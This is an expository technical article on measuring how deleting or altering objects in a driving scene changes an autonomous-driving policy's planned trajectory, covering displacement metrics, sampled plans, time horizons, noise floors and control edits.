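# Measuring the effect of scene interventions on driving behavior

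## What a scene intervention is and what counts as an effect

A scene intervention is a deliberate change to one element of a driving scene, with everything else held fixed. Researchers use it to find out what a self-driving system depends on. They remove a pedestrian, turn a red light green, or move a construction site into the next lane, then run the system again and compare its behavior with the original run. These tests are needed because many current systems are large neural networks that learned to drive by copying recorded drives, and nobody can tell from a network's weights which object in view made it brake.

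Computing the difference between two runs is simple. Deciding what the difference means is harder, and one small case is enough to show why.

### One pedestrian, two plans

A car travels at 36 km/h, or 10 meters per second, toward a pedestrian standing in its lane 20 meters ahead. The driving model under test, which researchers call the policy, turns sensor data or a list of detected objects into a plan, which is a series of positions for the car to reach at set times over the next few seconds. The plan therefore sets the car's speed as well as its direction. Here the policy plans to brake, and the last position, four seconds ahead, is 16 meters up the road, 4 meters short of the pedestrian.

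An engineer now erases the pedestrian from the policy's input and runs the policy again. The new plan keeps the car at 10 meters per second and ends 40 meters up the road, so the two plans' endpoints are 24 meters apart.

In this procedure, which Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) call counterfactual analysis in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, the experimenter changes one input in a controlled way, keeps all the others fixed, and attributes the difference in output to that input. Scenes with pedestrians also tend to have crossings and slower traffic, so comparing them with other scenes would mix the effects of all three. A paired comparison avoids this because the other road users, the car's recent motion and the route instruction are the same in both runs. If a policy draws random numbers while it plans, the two runs must also share a random seed. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) used a shared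 seed in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* when they removed objects from the camera frames of three driving models.

Much of the literature calls the edited run a counterfactual. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) uses that word only for what would have happened in a particular episode that has already been observed, and distinguishes it from the general effect of an intervention and from plain prediction. The pedestrian case meets this stricter definition for the plan, because the engineer can rerun the same program on the same moment. The rerun doesn't establish what would have happened on the road, since the pedestrian might have jumped back.

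The engineer can edit the policy's input, the network's internal features or the simulated world. *What Do They See?* (Panda, Maia and colleagues, 2026) erased objects from the camera image, and *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving* (Gupta, Biswas and colleagues, 2023) deleted the laser-scanner points that fell on a vehicle. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) edited an object list, which is all its policy receives about other road users. Inside the network, *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) set the features that represent one detected road user to zero. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) turned single features up and down and found that the plan swerved or braked accordingly. An edit to the simulated world can remove a pedestrian, for example, from the road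 as well as from the policy's input.

An edit can also leave every object in place and change only a property of the scene, such as the speed limit. In a scene with a crossing pedestrian, Gerstenecker and colleagues raised only the limit, from 50 to 100 and then 120 km/h, and PlanT 2.0's planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian each time. The policy does not receive the car's current speed, and they suggest that it infers the speed, and therefore the braking distance, from the limit.

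The engineer so far has only two plans, and a test that stops there is an open-loop test, which scores the plan but never carries it out. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives in simulation and meets the consequences of its own actions. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu et al., 2026) describes the difference as whether the policy is tested in situations that a human driver got into or in situations that it got itself into. Some benchmarks fall in between. NAVSIM, for example, simulates the outcome of each plan, and its second version adds views from points near the human driver's path. But as *LaWanle* (2026) points out, those views are rendered in advance, so the policy still never gets a view that its own plan produced. A policy that fails to brake for the pedestrian now may brake half a second later or may drift into a position from which it cannot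 recover, and an open-loop test does not show which would happen.

### Did the plan move, did it get more accurate, did it get safer?

The 24 meters between the endpoints show only that the plan moved. This distance is the plan displacement, measured between the plans made with and without the intervention, and evaluators either average it over time or take it at the last point. Measuring accuracy requires the displacement error, the distance between a plan and the path that the human driver took in the recording. The two are easy to confuse because the same formula computes both, and both are often called "average displacement error." Manalu and colleagues warn that when the formula is applied to two plans from one model, it measures the change that the intervention caused, not planning error. They add that a larger change does not make a plan better, worse or less safe.

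The pedestrian case shows how widely the answers can differ. Suppose the human driver in the recording steered around the pedestrian through an empty neighboring lane and covered 36 meters in the same four seconds. Measured along the road, the braking plan ends 20 meters short of the human driver, and the plan made without the pedestrian ends 4 meters beyond. Erasing the pedestrian moves the end of the plan by 24 meters, cuts its final error from 20 meters to 4, and sends the car through the spot where the pedestrian stands. The arithmetic is correct, but as Guan and colleagues say of recorded paths in general, the log records one driver's choice in one course of events, and another path may be just as good or better.

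In real policies, too, how far an intervention moves the plan is separate from whether it makes the plan more accurate. Panda and colleagues erased 2,975 objects, one at a time, from scenes in nuScenes, a collection of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore. After each erasure they had Alpamayo 1, a model that takes in camera images and outputs written reasoning and a trajectory, plan again. The erasure brought the model's best sampled plan closer to the human path in 49.3 percent of cases, about what chance would give. Among the 360 objects whose removal shifted the plan by more than about half a meter on average, the rank correlation between the size of the shift and the change in accuracy was 0.03. These results give no evidence that displacement could be used as a substitute for accuracy. The sizes of the shifts may not carry over to normal use, because the model received one still image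 from the front camera and blanks from all the others.

Accuracy is not a reliable measure of safety either. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), a policy called VaVAM drove through simulated versions of nuScenes scenes. Its plans had a median distance from the human path of 1.2 meters in episodes that ended in a collision and 2.0 meters in episodes that it completed. The two groups may differ in scene difficulty, so the gap does not show that accuracy is harmful, but it does show that a low error cannot be taken as a sign of safe driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) also cites earlier comparisons of whole systems that found no reliable correlation between displacement errors and closed-loop driving scores. According to *LaWanle*, part of the reason is that displacement errors on nuScenes reward a model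 for extrapolating the car's own motion, which requires very little information about the road.

The size of a displacement is not a reliable measure of its effect on safety. In one of Guo and colleagues' synthetic scenes, a simple planner slows down for three roadside objects that could not get in its way, and covers 23.0 meters. With those objects hidden, it covers 35.9 meters along a clear lane. The 12.9-meter difference is large, but slowing for the objects protects nobody. Conversely, a small displacement can matter for safety. PlanT 2.0 learned from an expert program that passes obstacles with very little clearance, and Gerstenecker and colleagues trace a number of side-swipe collisions to slight deviations from such paths. In the VaVAM experiments, a correction that changed the plans' distance from the human route by only centimeters raised the closed-loop score by 16.5 points.

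### Reliance, and the part of it that matters for safety

A policy relies on a scene element if its behavior changes when someone alters that element. For example, if a policy speeds up once the engineer deletes the car in front, it relied on that car. Guo and colleagues measure reliance as the size of the change in the plan after they remove an object. The definition is deliberately broad. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, who call the same thing relevance, count any impact on the car's driving, and contrast this with earlier definitions under which an object is relevant only if failing to detect it could lead to harm.

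Safety-relevant reliance is a narrower notion that covers only reliance that changes how well the car avoids harm. Reliance on the pedestrian is a clear example, because the plan made without the pedestrian would hit the pedestrian. A less obvious example is in PlanT 2.0, where Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones behind a construction sign but left the sign. The policy no longer planned to go around the obstacle, which showed that it had been reacting to the cones and ignoring the sign. Its reliance on the cones is safety-relevant because the cones keep it from driving into the construction site. This reliance is also a defect, because a construction site without cones is still an obstacle.

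An incidental plan change is a change in the plan that has no bearing on safety. For example, if an engineer deletes a parked van from an otherwise empty two-lane road, the policy might pick the left lane instead of the right. The plan shifts sideways by a full lane, but both plans are equally safe. Some of the stranger findings in Panda and colleagues' data may be incidental plan changes. In one scene, a tennis racket changed the plan more than any other object did. In others, a pedestrian who had already crossed affected the plan more than one who was stepping into the car's path. But the rankings of objects by their effect varied a lot between random seeds, so some of these findings could be due to chance.

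Whether an effect is relevant to safety depends on how the change in behavior affects the risk in that scene. The kind of object is only a clue, and sorting effects by object alone, with pedestrians as safety-relevant and mailboxes as incidental, can misclassify them. Guo and colleagues built a simulated planner with a deliberate flaw that made it brake for mailboxes. On their scale from 0 to 1, the average mailbox influenced the plan by 0.84 and the average pedestrian by 0.74. Braking for a mailbox delays the car by a few seconds on an empty street, but it could cause a rear-end collision if a truck is close behind, and the policy's reliance on a harmless object is then safety-relevant.

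An effect of zero is also hard to interpret. In *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026) placed a car at a junction with another vehicle approaching from the side. The other vehicle's presence shifted the car's plan by 6.1 meters on average when that vehicle was going to turn across the car's path, and by exactly zero when it was going to stop and give way. They conclude that the yielding vehicle is irrelevant, and that human annotators, who had labeled such a vehicle as relevant, were applying common sense that does not match the system's decisions. Gupta and colleagues would agree with the annotators. They count an object as important if a driver should watch it to drive safely, and this includes a vehicle that has no influence now but would become dangerous if it suddenly sped up or changed lanes.

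The two groups are answering different questions, both reasonable. One is whether the plan depends on the vehicle, which is a fact about the policy, and the other is whether the vehicle could cause harm, which is a fact about the scene and can't be learned by rerunning the policy. The construction sign in the PlanT 2.0 example also has zero effect, but in that case because the policy overlooks a real obstacle. A third kind of zero occurs when two vehicles block the same turn. If either one is removed, the car still has to wait for the other, so neither appears to have an effect.

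This is why no single number is enough. A displacement doesn't account for where other road users are or where they are heading, and a displacement error reflects only what one human driver did. Guo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from causal theory. They argue that if a misleading cue accompanies braking everywhere in the training data, the policy's sensitivity to that cue looks the same as its sensitivity to a true cause, and only outside information can distinguish the two. They get this information from the geometry of the scene, such as the time left before a collision and whether the object lies in the car's path.

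### The order of work

Before making a claim about safety, an evaluator has to measure the displacement between the two plans in one scene, since every later step uses those plans. The evaluator then needs to know how far the plan moves when nothing relevant has changed. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez found that PlanT 2.0's plans shift when they shuffle the object list, and a displacement no larger than that shift is not evidence of reliance. If the displacement is larger, the evaluator can assess safety by checking both plans against the pedestrian, who is still standing in the road.

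A dangerous plan may not lead to a collision, so the next step is to have the policy drive in simulation. The evaluator then averages results over many scenes, which can hide the few that call for a reaction. The junction where two vehicles block the same turn requires methods that handle several objects at once. Finally, the evaluator needs to test the measure itself on policies whose habits are already known. Guo and colleagues' mailbox planner is one such policy, with a flaw they put in by hand so they can check whether a measure finds it.

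## Measuring how far the planned trajectory moves

Both plans give the car's position at the same future times, so an evaluator can pair the positions by time and measure the gap between them. Write $p_t$ for the position at step $t$ of the original plan, $p'_t$ for the position at the same step after the edit, and $T$ for the number of steps. The average and final plan displacement are then

$$D_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert p'_t - p_t\rVert, \qquad D_{\text{final}} = \lVert p'_T - p_T\rVert,$$

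where the double bars stand for straight-line distance in meters.

For example, a car might be driving at 8 meters per second toward a pedestrian in its lane. When the engineer erases the pedestrian from the input, the policy produces a blind plan, which keeps the car at its current speed. When the pedestrian is visible, the policy brakes.

| Time | Blind plan | Plan with pedestrian visible | Gap |
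|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 m | 4 m | 0 m |
| 1.0 s | 8 m | 7 m | 1 m |
| 1.5 s | 12 m | 9 m | 3 m |
| 2.0 s | 16 m | 10 m | 6 m |

The average displacement is (0 + 1 + 3 + 6) / 4 = 2.5 meters, and the final displacement is 6 meters. The blind plan goes through the spot where the pedestrian stands, while the other plan stays short of it, so the policy's reliance on the pedestrian matters for safety.

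Suppose the same car is on an empty road with an advertising sign at the roadside. The policy slows down for the sign exactly as it did for the pedestrian, and returns to a steady 8 meters per second when the engineer erases the sign. The positions are the same as in the table, so the displacements are again 2.5 and 6 meters, but slowing down protected nobody. The formulas don't include what the object is or what a collision with it would mean. Refining them would not distinguish the two cases, because the two pairs of plans are identical. A refinement can only describe the change in driving more precisely, which is still useful for the later safety check.

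The two measures can also disagree. A car that swerves around a puddle and returns to its original path has a final displacement of zero but an average displacement well above zero. Panda and colleagues report both for this reason and rank objects by the average.

### Policies that sample many plans

Many recent policies use random sampling to plan and can produce several different plans for one scene, so there is no single plan to compare. Some also provide no way to rank their samples. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) notes that the released version of Alpamayo 1.5, a successor to the Alpamayo 1 model that Panda and colleagues tested, provides no cost, confidence or likelihood for each sample. The paper's evaluation scored the first trajectory the model produced. Comparing one sample from each run is a poor way to measure an intervention, because the difference between the samples is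 partly due to chance.

Panda and colleagues average the samples instead. If $p_{k,t}$ is the position at step $t$ in sample $k$ of $K$, the mean trajectory and the displacement between means are

$$\bar p_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{k,t}, \qquad D_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \bar p'_t - \bar p_t\rVert,$$

and the final displacement is again the last term, $\lVert \bar p'_T - \bar p_T\rVert$.

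Researchers who forecast trajectories usually report only the error of the best of K samples, the one closest to the path the recorded vehicle took. This is a reasonable way to check whether the samples included the true future, but it is misleading as a measure of whether an object affected the plan. Suppose that with a pedestrian visible, five of six samples brake and end at 10 meters, while the sixth drives on to 16 meters. Without the pedestrian, all six end at 16 meters. A best-of-six comparison uses only the closest pair of samples, so it gives a final displacement of zero, although the pedestrian made five of the six samples brake. The mean trajectories end at 11 and 16 meters, a displacement of 5 meters. Panda and colleagues make the related objection that an edited run can produce one trajectory close to the originals by chance, so a best-of-K measure mixes sampling noise with the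 object's influence. Drawing more samples makes such a match more likely.

The mean can also hide an edit's effect. If an edit turns six straight plans into three that swerve left and three that swerve equally far right, the mean trajectory still runs straight ahead, although none of the six samples does. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) define the effect of a hazard more generally, as a divergence between the full distributions of trajectories with and without it. Their experiments use simpler quantities, though, including the displacement between means of six samples. Plotting the individual samples takes little effort and helps catch swerves that cancel out in the mean.

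### Separating speed from path

An evaluator can split the gap between paired positions into a part along the road, which mostly reflects speed, and a part across the road, which reflects the path. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) does this for displacement errors, using coordinates aligned with the route. With fixed axes, braking alone on a bend would look partly like steering, because the car ends up at an earlier point on the curve.

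Cercola and colleagues ran Alpamayo 1.5 on 120 recorded clips of driving at moderate speed on curving roads, first with its full input and then with one part missing or replaced. Removing the record of the car's own recent motion shifted the plan along the road about ten times as far as blanking the cameras did. Across the road, the two shifts were much closer in size. In a figure that combined both directions, the large shifts along the road would dominate, and the cameras would seem to matter very little even though they affect steering considerably. In another 120 clips of unusual events, such as work zones and dense pedestrian traffic, the ratio along the road was about 12.

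A model that has lost its record of the car's speed has little basis for planning how far to travel, so we would expect a large shift. These ratios therefore don't prove that the model is careless. But the experiment does show that an evaluator should look at the plan's speed to find a missing reaction to an obstacle.

Cercola and colleagues also report the root-mean-square displacement, which gives more weight to large gaps because it squares them before averaging. In the braking example, it is 3.4 meters instead of 2.5. Papers that use different measures may therefore report different figures for the same plans.

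### Keeping the sign

Displacement is a distance, so it is never negative. If the policy had sped up on seeing the pedestrian and ended 6 meters farther along the road than the blind plan, the final displacement would still be 6 meters. The simplest way to distinguish speeding up from braking is to subtract the distance traveled in the blind plan from the distance traveled in the plan made with the pedestrian visible. Cercola and colleagues define a plan's forward reach as the distance it covers before the car stops, or over the whole plan if the car never stops. In the braking example, seeing the pedestrian changes the forward reach by −6 meters.

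The sign of a change can be informative even when the change is small. In the CARLA simulator, Cercola and colleagues placed a stopped vehicle 8 meters ahead of the car and turned it from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of Alpamayo 1.5's written explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 percent, while the planned reach increased slightly, by 0.41 meters. Some of that increase might be because a vehicle standing crosswise takes up less of the lane's length, but the plan did not shorten as it would have if it had matched the explanations.

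Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, measured whether the plan moved toward or away from the pedestrian. They erased pedestrians from real camera frames and compared the plans of six published policies with and without them. The plan moved in 121 combinations of policy and scene. The pedestrian's presence increased the car's distance from the pedestrian in 43 of them and reduced it in 42. An average of unsigned displacements would count all 121 as responses to the pedestrian.

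A negative change in reach means only that the car travels less far, which is not safer in every scene.

### Choosing the time horizon

If the plans in the braking example had ended after one second, the average displacement would have been 0.5 meters and the final displacement 1 meter. Extending the plans to two seconds raises these to 2.5 and 6 meters, even though the policy's behavior is the same.

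Small differences in control produce differences in position that grow quickly with time. According to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), Alpamayo 1 outputs an acceleration and a curvature for each of 64 steps of 0.1 seconds. Software converts these into positions. If an edit changes the acceleration by a constant amount $a$, the positions differ by $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$ after $t$ seconds. A difference of 0.2 meters per second squared, which a passenger would hardly notice, separates the plans by 0.1 meters after one second, 0.6 meters after 2.5 seconds and 4.1 meters at the end of the 6.4-second plan.

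Published horizons cover most of this range. *WorldLens* (2025), which tests whether a planner makes the same plan from generated video as from real video, compares only the first second. Yang and colleagues use 2.5 seconds, the longest horizon all six of their policies share, while *XCoT-VLA* uses 6 seconds by default and 2 seconds for one analysis. A short horizon stays close to what the car will do before it plans again, but it can miss braking that begins late. Extending the horizon catches that braking but also inflates trivial differences. Reporting the displacement at several times avoids this choice and shows when the plans begin to separate.

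Speed affects the size of a displacement too. Cercola and colleagues found smaller shifts in their clips of unusual events, which they attribute to slower driving. Manalu and colleagues put displacements on a common scale by dividing them by the displacement from blanking all the cameras, which averaged between 2.4 and 3.3 meters, depending on the model and dataset. When they changed the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's written decision, the plan moved 0.64 meters farther than when they only paraphrased it, or 19 percent of the blank-camera displacement. The ratio needs to be reported with the distance in meters, because a model that hardly uses its cameras has a small denominator and can appear very responsive to everything else.

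### What moves Alpamayo 1

Panda and colleagues measured the largest set of single-object displacements among these studies. They took the frame with the most detected objects from each of 210 nuScenes scenes. A segmentation model outlined each object, and an image generator replaced the objects one at a time with plausible background. This gave 3,062 pairs of original and edited images. Alpamayo 1 planned a trajectory from each image three times, using a different random seed each time. The model received only a single front image, although it normally receives four recent images from each of four cameras.

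| Removed object | Number | Average displacement | Final displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.663 m | 1.889 m |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.540 m | 1.454 m |
| Truck | 183 | 0.505 m | 1.419 m |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 m | 1.399 m |
| Person | 604 | 0.458 m | 1.318 m |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.399 m | 1.022 m |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 m | 0.984 m |
| Umbrella | 20 | 0.284 m | 0.759 m |

Some of this ranking is desirable in a driving model. Traffic lights are small in the image, yet removing one moved the plan more than removing a car did. But fire hydrants rank above people, even though a hydrant on the sidewalk is rarely a reason to change a plan. There were only 17 hydrants, so a few unusual scenes could explain their high rank. Buses and trucks may rank high partly because they fill more of the image. Removing larger objects tended to shift the plan more, although the correlation was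 weak, at about 0.25.

The shifts also vary widely around the averages. Removing a car moved the plan by less than 0.054 meters in a quarter of cases and by less than 0.393 meters in three quarters, but the largest shift was 7.8 meters. A minority of cases therefore contributes much of the average for cars. In every row, the final displacement is between 2.6 and 2.9 times the average displacement. A constant difference in acceleration or curvature would give a factor of 3, so the figures are consistent with plans that start nearly together and move apart until the end.

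Panda and colleagues could identify the color of 119 of the 531 traffic lights from their pixels. Removing a red light moved the plan by 0.758 meters on average, compared with 0.229 meters for a green one. They suggest that a car waiting at a red light has few options, and that removing the light gives it more. We would expect this pattern from a model that obeys red lights, but the displacement doesn't record direction, so it doesn't establish that the plans without the red light continued into the junction. Because the rankings of individual objects are unstable, the averages by class are more trustworthy than any claim about a particular object.

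The correlation of 0.03 between the size of a shift and the change in accuracy comes from the same data. It covers 360 objects with average shifts of at least 0.516 meters. Panda and colleagues describe these as the top quarter, although 360 is only about 12 percent of the 2,975 objects in the accuracy analysis. The correlation uses the signed change in accuracy, so it means that a larger shift does not make accuracy more likely to improve than to worsen, or the reverse. It does not show whether larger shifts bring larger changes in both directions. Some changes were large. In one scene, removing either of two cars brought the model's best sample closer to the human path, by 2.49 meters for one car and 1.90 meters for the other.

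### Why the error against the human drive reacts so little

Displacement error replaces one of the two plans with the recorded human path. With $g_t$ for the human driver's position at step $t$, the average error of a plan is

$$E(p) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert p_t - g_t\rVert .$$

To measure an intervention this way, an evaluator has to subtract the error before it from the error after it, $E(p') - E(p)$. By the triangle inequality, the magnitude of this difference is at most the average plan displacement. It can be far smaller, because a plan can move a long way without getting closer to the human path or farther from it.

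In the braking example, suppose the human driver slowed gradually and moved into the next lane to pass the pedestrian, reaching 4, 7.5, 10.5 and 13 meters along the road. The braking plan falls short of these positions by 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 3 meters, and the blind plan overshoots them by the same amounts. Measured along the road, both plans have an average error of 1.25 meters. Erasing the pedestrian therefore moved the plan by an average of 2.5 meters without changing its error. Including the sideways distance to the next lane would increase both errors equally.

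Well before the current models appeared, researchers noticed that this error depends little on a policy's camera input. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) blanked every camera of VAD, a planner that detects objects and maps the road from images. Its detection and mapping scores fell to zero, but its average displacement error on nuScenes rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 meters. When they left the cameras on and halved the speed reading, the error rose to 3.19 meters. A small network with no camera input, only the car's own motion and a route command, had an error of 0.35 meters. Straight driving makes up 73.9 percent of nuScenes, which helps explain why continuing the current motion produces such a low error.

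Blanking the cameras raised the rate at which VAD's plans crossed the edge of the road from 2.47 to 3.71 percent, and the rate at which they collided with other road users from 0.33 to 0.54 percent. Displacement error barely reflected either change. An average over recorded driving also includes few scenes that would reveal a missing reaction. Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of nuScenes frames in which a car was still approaching a stationary obstacle in its path at speed, because human drivers rarely let that situation arise.

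Two results from 2026 repeat the finding with edits to particular road users. On nuScenes frames with a pedestrian nearby, Yang and colleagues found that erasing the pedestrian changed the average error of their six policies by at most 0.07 meters. For three of the six, the error got slightly smaller, so a benchmark based on it would have rated them as better drivers with the pedestrian missing. The errors changed so little partly because most of the plans hardly moved. The plans of SimLingo, a policy trained in simulation, moved more. Yang and colleagues score how steady each plan is when the pedestrian requires no reaction, and SimLingo's score corresponds to a typical displacement of about 0.4 meters. Its average error changed by only 0.07 meters, though the two figures come from somewhat different sets of scenes.

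Guo and colleagues worked with SparseDrive, a planner that also drives from camera images, on 81 nuScenes frames. They masked road users that the planner relied on but that, by their geometric test, could not affect the car. The average error rose from 0.89 to 0.96 meters, with increases of between 0.06 and 0.08 meters at one, two and three seconds. They conclude that displacement error does not detect changes in what a planner relies on. But they also report that the masking moved the plan only marginally, and a small movement would leave even a sensitive measure nearly unchanged, which weakens the evidence for their conclusion. The increase is still a problem for anyone who uses the error to judge planners, because the planner scores slightly worse when it stops relying on objects that could not get in its way.

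## Separating an effect from noise and from the edit itself

Although displacement error can stay the same while a plan moves, plan displacement is above zero even when nothing in the scene has changed. Distances are never negative, so random variation always adds to them instead of canceling out. An evaluator who removes a mailbox and measures a shift of 0.9 meters needs to know how much of it came from randomness in the policy's planning or from traces the editing software left in the image.

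### How far apart two identical runs end

Suppose that over many runs of one unedited scene, a policy's endpoint varies with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.5 meters along the road and 0.5 meters across it. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or 0.71 meters, on each axis. If the variation follows a bell curve and each run averages $K$ samples before the comparison, the average distance between the two endpoints is

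$$E[D] = \sigma\sqrt{\pi / K}.$$

| Samples per run | Average distance | Distance that 1 percent of pairs exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 m | 2.15 m |
| 6 | 0.36 m | 0.88 m |
| 16 | 0.22 m | 0.54 m |
| 64 | 0.11 m | 0.27 m |

The evaluator has to average the plans before measuring the distance. Averaging the distances from 16 pairs of single samples gives a steadier figure, but it is still about 0.89 meters because every distance is positive.

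Published scores often contain this kind of noise. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) scored a driving model on one sampled trajectory per input and reported no confidence intervals. In robotics, *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) repeated one experiment ten times in the same simulated scenes. The robot's average success rate still varied noticeably, because the part of the model that generates actions starts from random noise.

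Noise in closed-loop results can be similar in size to the effect being measured. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) compared two sets of runs of the same method in the driving simulator MetaDrive. The share of episodes that ended in catastrophe differed between the sets by 7 to 8 percentage points at each of three difficulty levels. The difference between two training methods on the hardest level was of similar size, at 12.2 points.

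### Setting a noise floor

The noise floor is the plan displacement that appears when nothing relevant has changed. To measure it, an evaluator runs the unedited scene many times with different random seeds, using as many samples per run as the edited scene will get, and records the distances between pairs of runs. To count as an effect, the shift measured after the edit must exceed a high percentile of those distances, such as the 99th. The average is too low a threshold for a single object in a single scene, because almost half of pure-noise distances exceed it.

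For example, removing a pedestrian might move the end of the mean trajectory by 0.7 meters. That is above the table's 0.54 meters for 16 samples per run but below its 0.88 meters for six. With only six samples, chance could explain the shift, so the evaluator should draw more before concluding that the policy does not respond to the pedestrian. An average over many scenes also depends on which scenes the evaluator picked, a separate source of error.

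Sharing a random seed between the original and edited runs lowers the noise floor. A diffusion planner, for example, refines random numbers into a trajectory, so starting both runs from the same numbers cancels much of the variation. When the endpoints of paired runs have a correlation of 0.9, the average distance in the single-sample example falls from 0.89 to 0.28 meters. Yang and colleagues fixed the seed of DiffusionDrive, one of their six policies, for this reason. Manalu and colleagues repeated their paired comparisons with three seeds so that the result did not depend on a single draw.

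A paired test needs a noise floor measured with a harmless edit, run with the same seed as the edit under study. Rerunning the unedited scene with that seed can set the floor too low. The policy normally produces the same plan, so the floor appears to be zero, but every edit alters some of the input, and even a harmless alteration can lead the policy to choose a different trajectory.

In models that write text before they plan, pairing may also cancel less noise than expected. If the edit changes one early word, the rest of the text can diverge, and the shared random numbers no longer produce matching choices.

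### Unstable rankings

Panda and colleagues ranked the objects in each scene by how far removing them moved Alpamayo 1's plan, once for each of three random seeds. Only 5.7 percent of objects kept exactly the same rank, and 39.7 percent of the top-three objects stayed in the top three. An object's highest and lowest ranks differed by an average of 4.7 places, in scenes with about 15 objects.

The rankings still contain some information. If the order were random in a scene with 15 objects, about 0.4 percent of objects would keep the same rank in all three runs, and about 4 percent of the top three objects in the first run would stay in the top three in both other runs. Panda and colleagues conclude from the instability that the model rarely relies on a single object. The instability could also arise because many objects have almost no effect. A quarter of the car removals moved the plan by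 about 5 centimeters or less, and a centimeter or two of noise is enough to reorder objects with effects that small.

A noise floor would help decide between these explanations, but Panda and colleagues do not report one. Without it, we also can't tell whether the 0.28 meters for umbrellas is an effect at all. They averaged the distances over three seeds for their final rankings, which makes the numbers steadier but doesn't remove the noise from them.

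They also report that in 70.5 percent of scenes, the object with the largest effect was more than two standard deviations above the scene's average, which they interpret as a sign that one object usually has a disproportionate influence. But even if all 15 distances in a scene were pure noise, the largest would typically be 1.7 to 2 standard deviations above the average. The median in their scenes was 2.35, so the excess over chance is much smaller than it first appears.

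### A floor from shuffled input

Even a deterministic policy can have a noise floor. Shuffling PlanT 2.0's object list changes its plan because the network treats each position in the list differently. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured these changes in simulation and used the 99th percentiles as floors: 2.0 meters per second for the planned speed and 1.5 meters for the planned path. This floor suits object removal well because deleting an object can also shift the positions of the entries after it.

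Their relevance score for an object is the larger of two ratios,

$$R = \max\left(\frac{\Delta v}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\ \frac{D_{\text{path}}}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right),$$

where $\Delta v$ is the change in planned speed when the object is removed and $D_{\text{path}}$ is the average distance between the two planned paths. PlanT 2.0 gives its path as 20 points one meter apart, so $D_{\text{path}}$ describes where the car goes and leaves out when it gets there. An object is relevant if its score is greater than 1.

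Suppose a slow car is ahead on a road with one lane in each direction. Removing it raises the planned speed by 5 meters per second and shifts the path by 0.3 meters. The ratios are 2.5 and 0.2, and the score is the larger one, 2.5. On a wider road, the policy might overtake the same car without slowing. Removing the car would then shift the path by perhaps 3 meters and hardly change the speed, for a score of 2. Because the score uses the larger ratio, it reflects either reaction.

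The floors are high, however. If a pedestrian makes the policy slow from 10 to 8.2 meters per second and move over by 1.2 meters, the ratios are 0.9 and 0.8, so the pedestrian counts as irrelevant, even though the lower speed alone would cut the energy of a collision by a third. A score below 1 means only that shuffling could have produced a change of that size. The policy may still have responded to the pedestrian.

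False alarms remain possible too. Since an object can pass on either ratio, between 1 and 2 percent of objects with no effect of their own would score above 1. In a scene with 20 such objects, the chance of at least one false alarm is between 18 and 33 percent if the errors are independent. The floors are also the same for every scene, so if shuffling disturbs the plan more at junctions than on straight roads, they are too low for junctions and too high for straight roads.

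### What each control edit rules out

Reruns and shuffles do not show whether a shift in the plan came from side effects of editing the image. When software removes a pedestrian, it paints in new background and may leave a shadow behind or alter the surrounding pixels. A control edit is one that should not change the correct plan, and different control edits rule out different explanations for a shift.

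The simplest control sends the image through the same editor with an instruction to change nothing. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used this control outside driving, with 500 images and a model that judges whether a statement fits a picture. It measured the change in the model's answer probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1. The average change was 0.096 when the editor removed an object and 0.035 when it was told to preserve the image. When the model reasoned in writing before answering, the averages were 0.138 and 0.079. Removal had the larger effect in both cases, but with written reasoning, the control edit produced a change more than half as large as removal did.

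An editor that preserves an image doesn't have to generate any background, so this control can miss problems with the painted-in patch. Yang and colleagues tested for these problems by pasting such patches onto empty road. The patches changed the plans 5 to 17 percent as much as removing a pedestrian did, so the patch explains only a small part of the effect.

An incomplete removal causes the opposite error and makes the effect look too small. Yang and colleagues checked their images with a separate object detector, which found a pedestrian in every original image and in 8.5 percent of the edited ones. Manalu and colleagues had five people rate three removal programs, and chose the one that also erases shadows, reflections and glare. They discarded a scene if, for example, the glow of a removed car's taillights was still visible.

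Object size is another possible explanation, especially for the large effects of buses and trucks in Panda and colleagues' data. *Auto-JEPA* (2026) controlled for size by masking random regions with the same total area as the road users. Its planner first predicts the car's future motion as a set of internal features, and the test measured how much masking changed those features. Over 15,364 samples, the average change was 0.080 for masks over all moving road users and 0.027 for random masks. In 28.9 percent of samples, the random masks changed the prediction at least as much as the road-user masks did. Some random masks may have covered lane markings or other useful parts of the image.

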